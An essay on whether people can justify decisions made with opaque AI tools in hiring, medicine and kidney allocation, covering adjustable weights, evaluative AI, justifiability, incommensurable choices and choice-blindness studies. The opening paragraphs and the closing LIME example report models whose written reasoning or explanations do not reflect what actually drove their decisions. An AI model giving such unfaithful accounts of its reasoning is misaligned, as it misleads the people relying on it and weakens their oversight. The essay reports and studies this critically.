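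*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, as with a long calculation that it can't do in one step. The review also notes that models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached an answer. A model may find screening one CV easy enough to do without the reasoning it writes down, which would make it risky to rely on that reasoning in hiring.

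*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models by asking them to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models made more edits that worked. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and more like the ones people would make, but fewer of them changed the decision. So an explanation can become more convincing as it becomes less accurate. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to train models against this. The method changes one detail of a case, then rewards the model for mentioning that detail if it affected the decision and for leaving it out if it didn't.

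Herbert can run a similar check himself. If the model writes that April's short jobs counted against her, he can lengthen them in a copy of her application and submit it again. If the result changes, he has some evidence that the stated reason mattered. If it doesn't, either the short jobs made no difference or something else was also enough to exclude her. Even then, the short jobs might be a good reason to prefer another candidate, and Herbert could weigh them himself. But he couldn't use the tool's record of accuracy to support that reason, because the record reflects whatever process produced the recommendations.

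### Letting users choose the weights

Zeiser's remedy for users who don't share the priorities built into a tool is to make the tool adjustable. He discusses McDougall's proposal that medical AI should be "value-flexible", so that each patient's ranking of treatments could reflect how that patient weighs comfort against a longer life. McDougall thinks such tools might even help doctors and patients decide together, because somebody would have to ask patients what they want before the program could rank their treatments.

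Susan's choice between two candidates shows what a setting can add. Suppose her tool scores each candidate out of ten for experience and for potential. The winner has 5 for experience and 8 for potential, and the runner-up has 9 and 5. If experience has weight *w* and potential has the rest, their totals are

winner: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

runner-up: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*

The winner is ahead as long as *w* is less than 3/7, or about 43%. If Susan has set it at 40%, the winner scores 6.8 and the runner-up 6.6. She can tell the runner-up that his experience was better, that the company cares somewhat more about potential, and that he would have won if experience had counted for more than 43%. This answers his question because it explains why the other candidate came out ahead, and Susan chose the weight that decided it.

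It also shows her how close the decision was. If she would have been just as happy with a weight of 45%, her reasons don't favour either candidate, and she shouldn't tell the runner-up that they do. She couldn't see this in a tool that displays only the ranking.

The setting doesn't show Susan how the tool arrived at a score of 8 for one person's potential and 5 for the other's. If she can't find that out, she can defend her weights but not the scores they apply to. Many tools also have no such setting. A network trained to imitate other doctors' prescriptions has no separate weight for comfort, and its developers would have to build a different kind of tool to give it one.

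A tool's track record also covers only the weights it was tested with. If an auditor found that the tool's rankings were right 85% of the time with experience weighted at 70%, that figure doesn't apply to the rankings it produces with experience weighted at 40%. This is another reason to have tools make separate predictions and let the user combine them, because each prediction's record still applies whatever weights she chooses.

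Some adjustable tools choose the settings for the user. Zeiser uses Gal's classification, in which some programs let people select their preferences from a menu and others predict them from personal data. A tool that predicted Susan's weights from her past decisions might get them right, but she would know no more about them than if the vendor had chosen them. If she chose the weights herself, she could move the slider until her favourite came first. The company could prevent this by having her fix the weights before she sees any names.

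### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem starts with the recommendation. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right answer and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the points for and against it. When Miller put this choice to an audience of more than a hundred people, only three preferred Bluster, though the vote didn't test which friend helps people decide better. Most decision-support tools work like Bluster, and explaining their recommendations only adds arguments for them.

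Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin problems highlights the three most likely of seven possible conditions, and the doctor picks one to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis. It lists the irregular shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. She can then examine the other two conditions in the same way.

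His argument relies on research into how experts think. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best performers quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives reasons for a single answer does not help people look for evidence against it.

Of these methods, Miller's best helps a doctor answer a patient who asks, "Why this and not that?" She can say that the bleeding and scarring pointed to a carcinoma, that the itching didn't fit, and why she thought the first two mattered more. These findings are about the patient, who can correct them if they are wrong, and the doctor has weighed them herself.

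Miller's method takes more effort, so he recommends it for important decisions that people make fairly rarely. He accepts that users who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well. He cites experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues made people think before they saw a recommendation, for example by having them commit to an answer first. This slightly reduced their reliance on bad advice, but their overall performance didn't clearly improve, and they liked these versions least. Miller also concedes that his approach doesn't help to work out what the people affected by a decision care about, so the doctor would still have to ask her patient how he feels about a scar.

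The program's output still has judgements built into it. The program selects which three conditions to highlight, so a doctor who never looks at the other four has accepted its threshold for how unlikely a disease must be before she can ignore it. It also selects what to list as evidence. If the program is accurate because it responds to unnamed combinations of features, a list that includes only itching, bleeding and colour will leave out much of what makes it accurate. The doctor would have reasons to give her patient, but she might make a worse diagnosis than if she had followed the program.

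## Can a choice be justified without knowing how the tool reached it?

A doctor who never learns why a program recommended a drug may still be able to show that it was the right drug for her patient. She would have to find the reasons herself, in his test results and his goals for treatment. Babic and colleagues think this would be enough, because a justification needs only normative reasons, and these need not have played any part in producing the decision. They conclude that people can trust a tool that nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and its results are justifiable.

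They also think that explanations often answer the wrong question. Suppose a hospital has a program that predicts when its patients will die. The hard question is whether to tell them, and knowing exactly how the program arrived at each date wouldn't help anyone decide. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) argues similarly that what matters to patients is the effect something will have on their lives, not how it produces that effect. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws policy lessons from Singapore, suggests evaluating medical tools by their justifiability if nobody can explain them.

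### The appeal-court analogy

Babic and colleagues compare the person who reviews a tool's result to an American appeal judge who reviews a trial. The appeal judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them. She doesn't replace the trial judge's opinion of a witness with her own or investigate what really led him to his decision. Even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, she asks only whether he made a legal error and whether the reasons he gave are sound. If he had ruled on whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands, for example, she would assess his arguments about what the drafters intended, not whether he wanted to protect wetlands.

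But the appeal judge has an opinion to read. If a program gives a doctor only a ranking, she has no stated reasons to check and has to supply the reasons herself. Babic and colleagues partly concede this, saying the comparison is imperfect because an appeal reviews an existing justification, while a patient may be asking for a first one.

This doesn't defeat their view. An American appeal court may uphold a judgment on a ground the trial judge never mentioned, if the record supports it. Courts are stricter with government agencies, and generally hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, because the law gave the decision to the agency and not to the judges. The doctor, unlike those judges, has the authority to make the decision under review, so she is entitled to supply her own reasons. But she needs a full record to work from, as an appeal court has.

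Suppose a program ranks kidney patients partly by a pattern in thousands of past transplants: people with a certain combination of test results tend to lose the new organ early. That is a good reason to rank such a patient lower, but the doctor won't find it in his file. She may find some other reason for his low rank, or none.

The doctor also needs the reasons against the tool's choice, because it is easy to find something to say for a result one already has. If a hospital compares patients on three criteria that vary independently, one patient will be ahead on all three in only a quarter of pairs. In the rest, each patient is ahead on something, so the doctor could truthfully say something in favour of either order. With five criteria, she could do so for fifteen pairs in sixteen. She has a justification only once she has weighed the reasons for each patient against each other, and she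 must be willing to find that the tool was wrong.

Babic and colleagues admit that motives sometimes matter in court. If the trial judge took a bribe, the appeal court will want to know, however good his opinion is. They call such exceptions extreme, but a tool that marks people down for their race, through a zip code or the name of a college, isn't a freak event. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines making a chess move because it leaves the board looking more balanced. It may be the best move available, and so a justified one, but nobody should take the same player's advice about the next. Good reasons that someone finds independently can show that this move was right. They don't show that it would be sensible to keep following the adviser, which a hospital needs to know if it will use its program on the next thousand patients. (Babic and colleagues do require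 reliability, which would rule out the chess player unless his taste in boards happened to win games.)

### Tom's place in the queue

Their main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and finds that an automated system has put him fairly low in the queue. When he asks why, Babic and colleagues would start with the expected costs and benefits of placing him there: how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how much healthy life he would gain compared with the others. They would also consider constraints that may hold whatever the consequences, for instance that his race and religion should never enter into the decision.

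Babic and colleagues then make the case extreme. Of a hundred patients in the queue, fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The white patients have the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this order. They consider one possible justification, that the order came from a fair random draw. They think a lottery could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances. They leave open whether a justification should concern the process, the outcomes or both, and expect the answer to depend on the context.

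The lottery shows how hard it is to ignore the process. A fair draw would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so anyone who saw this queue should suspect that something else produced it. To defend the order as the result of a fair procedure, Tom's doctor has to know what the procedure was.

The constraint on race raises the same difficulty. Suppose a tool ranks a patient low for surgery because of his race, and his doctor later finds that he is too ill for surgery anyway. She now has a good reason for his low rank, but she can't tell from it that the tool used his race. If the constraint is that race should never enter into a decision, normative reasons alone can't show that the constraint was met.

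Babic and colleagues are more convincing about outcomes. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak and then learns that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be justified if the white patients are sicker overall, but perhaps not if the hospital is missing illness in Black patients. The hospital can investigate this without understanding how any program works, and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions in much this way.

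But a justified pattern may not justify one person's place in it. Suppose the hospital corrects its queue so that the distribution by age, health and race no longer looks suspicious. Tom is still 57th, and another healthy Black patient in his twenties is 12th. If the two changed places, the hospital's statistics would stay the same. Whatever justifies the pattern supports both orders equally, so it doesn't explain why Tom isn't 12th. He needs a comparison between himself and the people ahead of him.

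Even a good comparison could come too late. If decision-makers owe people proper consideration, as Grant and colleagues argue, then a case that somebody assembles after Tom complains doesn't show that anyone considered him beforehand. Babic and colleagues value something similar, since they think that having to justify a decision can make people stop and think. The doctor gets that benefit for Tom only if she does the work before she accepts the ranking. (Whether reasons found afterwards could make the decision her own is a separate matter.)

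### If people already know which reasons count

Robbins agrees that the decision itself needs reasons, whoever or whatever made it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, because hitting does harm, but he doesn't mind that she can't say why she suddenly starts dancing. He also doesn't accept a good record in place of an explanation. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asks why, telling the nurse how good the surgeon is doesn't answer the question.

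Where a decision does need reasons, Robbins sees a catch-22. Suppose a bank's tool explains why it would refuse a loan. The explanation helps an employee only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, such as the applicant's debts, and which are not, such as his height. But if she knows that, Robbins argues, the bank can write the acceptable ones into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

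The doctor who justifies a tool's result without knowing how the tool reached it faces a similar problem, because if she can find all the reasons herself, it isn't obvious why she needed the tool.

Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to look only at college grades and admission test scores, and still need a tool to find the combination that picks out the most talented students.

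This is a good reply where the weights depend on prediction. Data can show how many test points predict as much success as a slightly higher grade average, and nobody could work that out by thinking about fairness. But once the school has the two weights, it can publish them as a formula and stop using the tool, which is what Robbins wanted. The reply is stronger for X-rays or long medical histories, where what the tool has learned can't be reduced to a formula, though the doctor can't inspect the weights in those cases.

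Data also can't determine how much weight each factor should have in a kidney queue. They can show how strongly a patient's age predicts a successful transplant, but not how much the chance of success should count relative to urgency. Past decisions show only how other people made that trade-off. Babic and colleagues accept this, since they think facts can't settle which ethical principle to put first and that people should do this reasoning themselves.

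Robbins also gives too little weight to the fact that people can recognise a good reason they would never have listed. He discusses a tool that uses a patient's exact eye colour in a diagnosis. Doctors couldn't say whether that was acceptable until researchers had tested it, and then they could include eye colour in an ordinary program. But many overlooked considerations need no research. If something reminds a doctor that her patient lives alone and three hours from the hospital, she sees immediately that this counts against a treatment that requires weekly visits. A tool that prompts her to reconsider can be useful even if she could, in principle, have justified the right decision without it.

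### Reasons that a patient can accept

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a medical treatment is justifiable to a patient only if it fits her values and she can see that it does. In their example, Hal and Sal are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each another six months, with a lot of suffering. Sal wants to be there when her daughter gives birth in six months, while Hal has settled his affairs and has nothing to wait for. Chemotherapy may be right for Sal and wrong for Hal, although the medical facts are the same.

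A patient needs reasons she can think about for herself, even when her doctor knows that the treatment fits. Suppose he has known her for thirty years, says "Trust me", and picks the option that is in fact best for her. She has good grounds to believe him, but Muralidharan and colleagues still find this authoritarian, because he has made himself the person who decides what happens to her body.

One proposal is to use two programs. The first recommends a treatment. The second, perhaps a language model, writes an argument for the recommendation that makes clear which values would justify it. The argument doesn't have to describe how the first program reached its result.

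In one example, Alice has advanced cancer and hopes to see her granddaughter born in six months. One program maximises quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines how long people live with how well, and it recommends palliative care. Another writes that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Alice can answer that she wants exactly those six months and will put up with the discomfort. Her doctor checks the medical claims, and she chooses chemotherapy.

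Muralidharan and colleagues think that a faithful explanation of how a program reached its recommendation could serve a patient worse than a good argument for following it. Suppose Hal learns that the program recommended palliative care largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in its training data. He might reject the advice as absurd. But palliative care may suit him very well, since he loves food and chemotherapy would give him nausea and mouth sores. If he hears that argument, he has a good reason to accept the recommendation, however the program reached it.

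Alice's case is less reassuring than it looks, because the program may have recommended palliative care after predicting that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. Muralidharan and colleagues mention this possibility when they criticise unexplained recommendations, but it is just as much a problem for their own proposal. If that prediction was the basis for the recommendation, and it was correct, Alice has rebutted an argument that had nothing to do with the result. She will spend her last months feeling ill and still miss the birth. To choose well, she needs the program's estimate of how long she would live with each treatment. Her doctor can do without it only if he has a good estimate of his own, and he may be using the program because its estimates are better than his.

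An early description of "justifying AI" on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog suggests that a nonsensical argument for a recommendation could expose the recommendation as mistaken. The example comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described a program that prescribed milder treatment for pneumonia patients with asthma because it rated them as less likely to die. In the data, these patients had done better only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a second program wrote that asthma protects people from pneumonia, any doctor would notice the mistake.

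But the second program could write that the patient is young and breathing well, without mentioning asthma. That might be true and would sound like a good reason for milder treatment. A doctor who learned that asthma had lowered the patient's risk score would be much more likely to catch the error. So an argument independent of the tool can help someone defend a correct recommendation, but can also make a wrong one easier to believe.

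### Choices that reasons leave open

Tom's doctor may weigh everything in the file and find that the reasons favour neither of two patients. As Kozlovski points out, Raz thinks such cases are common.

Raz calls two options incommensurate if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some philosophers use "incommensurable" more loosely, for things people can rank without being able to say how far apart they are. For instance, oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal for breakfast, though nobody can say how much better.

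The usual case for thinking that two options can be unequal even when neither is better is the small-improvement argument, which the philosophy index PhilPapers traces to Ronald de Sousa, Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. If Raz's careers in law and music were exactly equal, any improvement to one, such as an extra £500 a year in law, would make it the better choice. Most people who were torn between the careers would still be torn, and if they are right to be, the careers weren't equal. Not everyone accepts this argument. John Broome, for example, thinks such comparisons are vague, so there is no definite answer to whether one option is "better", much as it can be unclear which of two men is balder.

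In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang argues that hard choices are hard because the options are "on a par", which is a fourth way for them to compare besides better, worse and equally good. She thinks more information wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it doesn't come from ignorance. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, which describes Chang's work on AI, gives the example of two differently qualified job candidates.

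Those who blame vagueness, as Broome does, often recommend making the comparison precise, a method called precisification. To settle who is balder, for example, people could agree to count hairs, although another measure would have been just as legitimate. Chang thinks a person can instead commit herself to one of the options, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits herself to music then has more reason to take up the clarinet, and has also made herself a certain kind of person.

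A tool that ranks every option hides hard choices. Ruth Chang says in a Cherwell interview (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that designers should teach AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people. This may be difficult. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify incommensurable options.

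### Two patients and one kidney

Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* raises a doubt about whether there is always a correct answer between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who pose exactly this choice. A scores 8 out of 10 on urgency and 5 on expected benefit. B scores 5 on urgency and 8 on benefit. If urgency has weight *w* and benefit has the rest, their totals are

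A: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*

B: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

| Weight on urgency | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

With a weight of 0.6 the tool recommends A, and with 0.4 it recommends B. Nothing about either patient has changed.

The equal totals in the middle row show a tie, not parity. If A's expected benefit rose from 5 to 5.1, A would win by 6.55 to 6.5, but a doctor who was torn between the two patients would still be torn. A weighted score can't show that two options are on a par. Kozlovski finds precise weights absurd for some decisions. He asks readers to imagine calculating the ideal response to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers, as though enough computing power could settle how much justice to trade for reconciliation.

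Weights can still be useful to people who don't believe that any single one is correct. Suppose the hospital thinks any weight on urgency from 0.4 to 0.6 would be reasonable, and a third patient, C, scores 4 on urgency and 7 on benefit. C would benefit more than A, which is a reason to choose C. But A leads C by 6.2 to 5.8 if the weight on urgency is 0.4, and by 6.8 to 5.2 if it is 0.6. The doctor can therefore tell C that A had the stronger claim on any reasonable weighting. She can show B only that giving A the kidney was permissible, not that A was the better choice.

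Kozlovski argues that a doctor who follows the tool must be able to say why the kidney goes to A and not to B. The doctor could say that either choice was acceptable. If the patients really are on a par, this answer is honest, and B learns from it that the kidney didn't go to someone with a weaker claim. But he doesn't learn what decided the matter, and he may well ask why she didn't toss a coin, which would at least have given him an even chance. If a hundred hospitals use the same tool with the same hidden weight of 0.6, patients like B will lose to patients like A every time, although the reasons never favoured A.

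Alternatively, she could say that a published weighting decided between them. The hospital chose a weight of 0.6 for urgency in advance and applies it to everyone, so she can tell B that he lost because the hospital gives more weight to urgency, and that he would have won if urgency had counted for less than half. This explains why A came first, but it doesn't show that A had the better claim, since another hospital could reasonably have chosen 0.4. Still, B can see that the rule was reasonable and that the hospital didn't invent it to get rid of him, and he can argue that the hospital should change it.

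To give this answer, the doctor has to know the weighting and know that the tool applied it. This seriously limits what Babic and colleagues have shown. If the reasons favour A, she can find them in the patients' files and defend the choice without knowing how the tool works. But when they leave the choice open, the files won't tell her why A came first, because the trade-off inside the tool determined the ranking. She then has to find out what the trade-off was, or set the ranking aside and decide in some other way.

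The doctor might decide by committing herself to helping the most urgent patients first. Chang's idea suits a doctor choosing between two strangers much less well than it suits Alice, who has to live with her choice between comfort and time and can decide which matters more to her. B could fairly ask why he should go without a kidney because of the kind of doctor she wants to be, and if her colleague has committed himself to maximising benefit, B's chances depend on who is on duty. It would be better for the hospital to make the commitment, but then it should publish the weighting and stick to it. Either way, somebody has to make the commitment, and a doctor who sees 6.8 against 6.2 and signs the form hasn't made one, because she doesn't know there was anything to decide.

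Kozlovski mentions that tools could be designed to detect such cases and leave them to people, but he warns that if such cases are common, a tool that never made a recommendation in them could be of little use. The hospital could still keep part of the ranking. Its tool could rank A ahead of C and return A and B to the doctor unranked, with a note that urgency favours one and benefit favours the other.

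## Does being able to justify a decision show that it is one's own?

A doctor can find good reasons for a tool's ranking after the tool has produced it, and those reasons may show that the ranking was right. Zeiser thinks that being able to give such reasons also guarantees that the decision was the doctor's own. If so, a hospital or company could find out whether its staff were deciding for themselves by asking them to defend their decisions.

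### The argument in steps

Zeiser states this guarantee only briefly. Applied to Susan, the recruiter whose tool ranks applicants by weights she can't see, the reasoning seems to be:

1. To justify hiring the top candidate, Susan must see the value-judgements behind the ranking.
2. If she sees them, she can endorse them.
3. If she endorses a value-judgement, it is her own.
4. If the value-judgements that shaped a decision are her own, the decision is attributable to her.
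5. So if Susan can justify hiring the top candidate, the decision is attributable to her.

Step 1 is false for many decisions. If the winner is better than the runner-up in every respect that Susan cares about, she can show this from their CVs, whatever the tool's weights are. She needs the weights only when each candidate is better in some respect and she has to explain why the winner's advantages counted for more. Zeiser may mean a more demanding kind of justification, in which Susan defends the tool's weighting as well as the hire. Step 1 would then be true, but asking Susan for good reasons would not be enough to test whether she could justify the decision, because somebody would also have to check that her reasons were the tool's.

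Step 2 is true, but it means only that Susan can endorse what she sees. Suppose she sees that the tool gives experience almost no weight and thinks this is foolish, but hires the tool's top candidate anyway because it's late on Friday. If that candidate also happens to be the best by her own standards, she can justify the hire even though she rejects the values that produced it. People can also give reasons they don't share, as when a press officer ably defends a policy he opposes.

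Whether step 3 holds depends on what counts as endorsement. If the screen shows that potential counts for 80%, and Susan has never thought about it and nods, it seems generous to call the judgement hers. Nearly everyone gets their values from somewhere else, so the problem isn't that the idea came from the tool. It matters more whether she would have objected to a figure of 20%, because if she would have nodded at that too, she hasn't endorsed anything.

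Step 4 leaves out timing. Suppose Susan hires someone on Friday, first sees the tool's weights on Monday, and finds that she agrees with them. The values that shaped the decision are now hers, but her agreement played no part in making it. Zeiser himself says that a lucky match between Susan's values and the tool's isn't enough, and this match was still a matter of luck when she made the hire.

### Four versions of Susan

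Whether Susan can justify the hire and whether her values guided it are separate questions, so there are four possibilities:

| What Susan did | Can she justify the hire? | Did her values guide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the weights, agreed with them, compared the CVs and hired the top candidate | Yes | Yes |
| Hired the top candidate without reading anything, then found good reasons | Yes | No |
| Chose by a feel for people that she can't put into words | No | Yes |
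| Hired the top candidate without reading anything, then found nothing to say | No | No |

The guarantee holds for the Susan who compared the CVs, and it doesn't cover the two versions of her who can't justify the hire. But an employer who used it as a test would misjudge the Susan who goes by feel. Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that experts often learn to judge by explicit reasons, practise until the judgement becomes automatic, and then forget the reasons. If Susan learned as a trainee to be wary of people who blame all their former colleagues, she may still be acting on that lesson when she says only that something about a candidate bothered her.

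The hard case is the version of Susan who follows the ranking blindly and finds good reasons afterwards. On Monday the runner-up writes to ask why he wasn't chosen, and she opens the two CVs for the first time. She sees that the winner has run a very similar project, speaks two useful languages and has earned two promotions in three years. These facts are true, and by Susan's standards they outweigh the runner-up's ten extra years in the trade. She can now justify the hire as well as anyone could, even though on Friday she would have hired whoever was at the top of the list.

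Some of the decision was still hers. She chose to rely on the tool, which may show that she values speed or doesn't care much who gets the job. But on Friday she didn't judge whether the winning candidate's promise outweighed ten years of experience.

Her ability to justify the hire might still be evidence that she weighed the candidates, even if it doesn't guarantee it. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that a company has 16 recruiters. Eight weigh the candidates, and eight take whoever the tool ranks first. The company looks for three qualities that vary independently, and the tool's choice between any two candidates has nothing to do with these qualities. The eight who weigh the candidates can all name a quality in which the winner was ahead. Those who follow the tool can do so unless the winner is behind on all three, which happens in one case out of eight (½ × ½ × ½), so on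 average seven of them can name one too. Of the 15 recruiters who can justify their choice, eight, or 53%, weighed the candidates, which is hardly more than the 50% the company would have guessed without asking.

Naming one advantage is less than a full justification, and a stricter test would identify more of the people who followed the tool, but only because the tool is bad. Anyone could justify selecting the people a good tool picks, so the better the tool is, the less a justification shows about whether Susan made the choice herself.

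### Reasons that could have changed the decision

Requiring that the reasons moved her would exclude the blind follower. Susan fails this requirement because the promotions she noticed on Monday can't have motivated her on Friday. But the requirement assumes most of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. If an employer already knows that Susan hired the winner for qualities she values, it knows that the decision expresses her values, and it learns nothing more about this from her ability to defend the decision.

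A different condition is that Susan would have decided otherwise without those reasons. This is easier to check, but the blind follower can meet it by accident. If the tool responds to promotions, it would have ranked the winner lower without them, and Susan would have hired someone else. The decision depended on the promotions, but only through the tool. To exclude this, one has to keep the ranking fixed and ask whether Susan would have turned the winner down if the winner had lacked everything Susan now mentions. The blind follower would still have hired her. All the reasons have to be removed at once, because a recruiter who was really moved by the promotions might have hired the same person for her languages alone. A company could test this by occasionally putting a plainly unsuitable candidate at the top of the list.

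Suppose Susan would pass. She reads the top candidate's CV before she hires, and she would refuse anyone who wasn't good enough. If ten of the forty applicants meet her standards, her values explain why the job went to one of those ten, but not why it went to this one rather than another of the ten. The decision is therefore hers up to a point, which fits Zeiser's view that attributability comes in degrees. If the runner-up was among the ten, though, Susan's values played no part in his losing. They would have only if she had compared him with the winner and been willing to change the order.

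### People who explain choices they did not make

The blind follower at least knows on Monday that she is looking for reasons she didn't have on Friday. Psychologists have found that people often don't know what influenced them but give reasons anyway.

The classic source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

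Another of their studies is closer to a job interview. Students watched a recorded interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in the version half of them saw, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, and most of them also found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both recordings. Their dislike of him had evidently made his accent seem worse, but they reported that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less.

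Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them. They add that they were bad at finding such situations, because their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stockings study because they confuse a mental process with its causes. This seems a fair objection to using the study here. A shopper may honestly have thought that the pair on the right was finer, and chosen it for that reason, even if its position made it seem finer. Her reason would be false, since the stockings were identical, but it would still be why she chose that pair, and her choice would still show that she values fine stockings.

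This is harder to say about choice blindness, an effect that Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when later reports were included.

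Participants' explanations for the swapped faces were as detailed, confident and emotional as those for faces they had chosen. Some must have been invented, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman in the swapped picture. Others reflected the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had liked her smile.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found much the same when people compared texts, a task closer to comparing CVs. Fifty people chose the better of two AI-written replies, then had to justify their choice on a page that sometimes displayed the reply they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page displayed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, this person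 praised it for being specific and accurate.

How often participants detect the swaps varies a lot between experiments. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), participants detected about 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. Participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) detected about 40%. The rates also depend on when the researchers ask. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), participants detected 19% of the swaps immediately but 61% at some point. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) noticed about 10% at the time, but more than half when asked later.

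One explanation of this difference is that people notice the swap but don't mention it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They gave 41 people pairs of colour photographs, swapped eight of each person's choices, and let them look at the swapped picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 84% of the swapped ones and made few false guesses. Their pupils had also widened more for swapped pictures than for ones they had chosen, even when they had not objected.

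The effect is therefore probably weaker than the first experiment suggested, though not always. In a study by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, people often remembered the swapped choice as their own. Grassi and colleagues also used more swaps than usual, and participants objected more often as the swaps went on. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swap at the time, although 31 identified it later.

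The new finding is hardly more comforting for Susan's employer than the old one. Ten of Grassi and colleagues' participants never objected to anything. Nine of them said they had taken the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. They knew they hadn't chosen it, but they answered because somebody asked why they had. A recruiter who gets a letter from a rejected candidate is under more pressure to produce an answer than they were. So even if choice blindness is partly politeness, people can fluently explain a choice that wasn't theirs.

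These experiments don't show that people usually invent their reasons, because the choices mattered little to the participants and the alternatives were often similar. A recruiter who had spent an hour interviewing the chosen candidate would surely notice if someone else were hired instead. But a recruiter who skims two hundred CVs with a tool's ranking beside them is more like the participants.

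### Are people as opaque as machines?

If people know so little about what moves them, one could argue that Susan loses nothing by using the tool. She could read every CV herself and still not know why she preferred the winner. Peters calls this the equal opacity argument and finds versions of it in the work of John Zerilli and colleagues and of Cameron Buckner, who cites the choice-blindness experiments. They argue that people explain their decisions with plausible reasons invented afterwards, that others generally accept this, and that demanding more from machines would therefore be a double standard.

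Peters replies that giving a reason commits the person who gives it, as well as describing what happened. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and the next day hires someone with even less, people will accuse her of inconsistency. Because she expects this, she will tend to keep to the reason she gave. That reason can therefore come to explain her later decisions even if it didn't explain the first.

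He supports this with later choice-blindness studies. In one, when participants chose again between the same faces, they kept picking the face they had given reasons for, even though they had originally rejected it. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement and were then misinformed about their rating. Many accepted the false rating and defended it. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

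A program that explains another program's output, as LIME does, makes no such commitment. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether offenders will be arrested again. The explanation attributes the prediction about one man to his age, but the system actually relied on his ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the data, the explanation will often seem to work, but it will stay false unless a programmer corrects it. A judge who gave age as her reason could make sure that she relied on age the next time.

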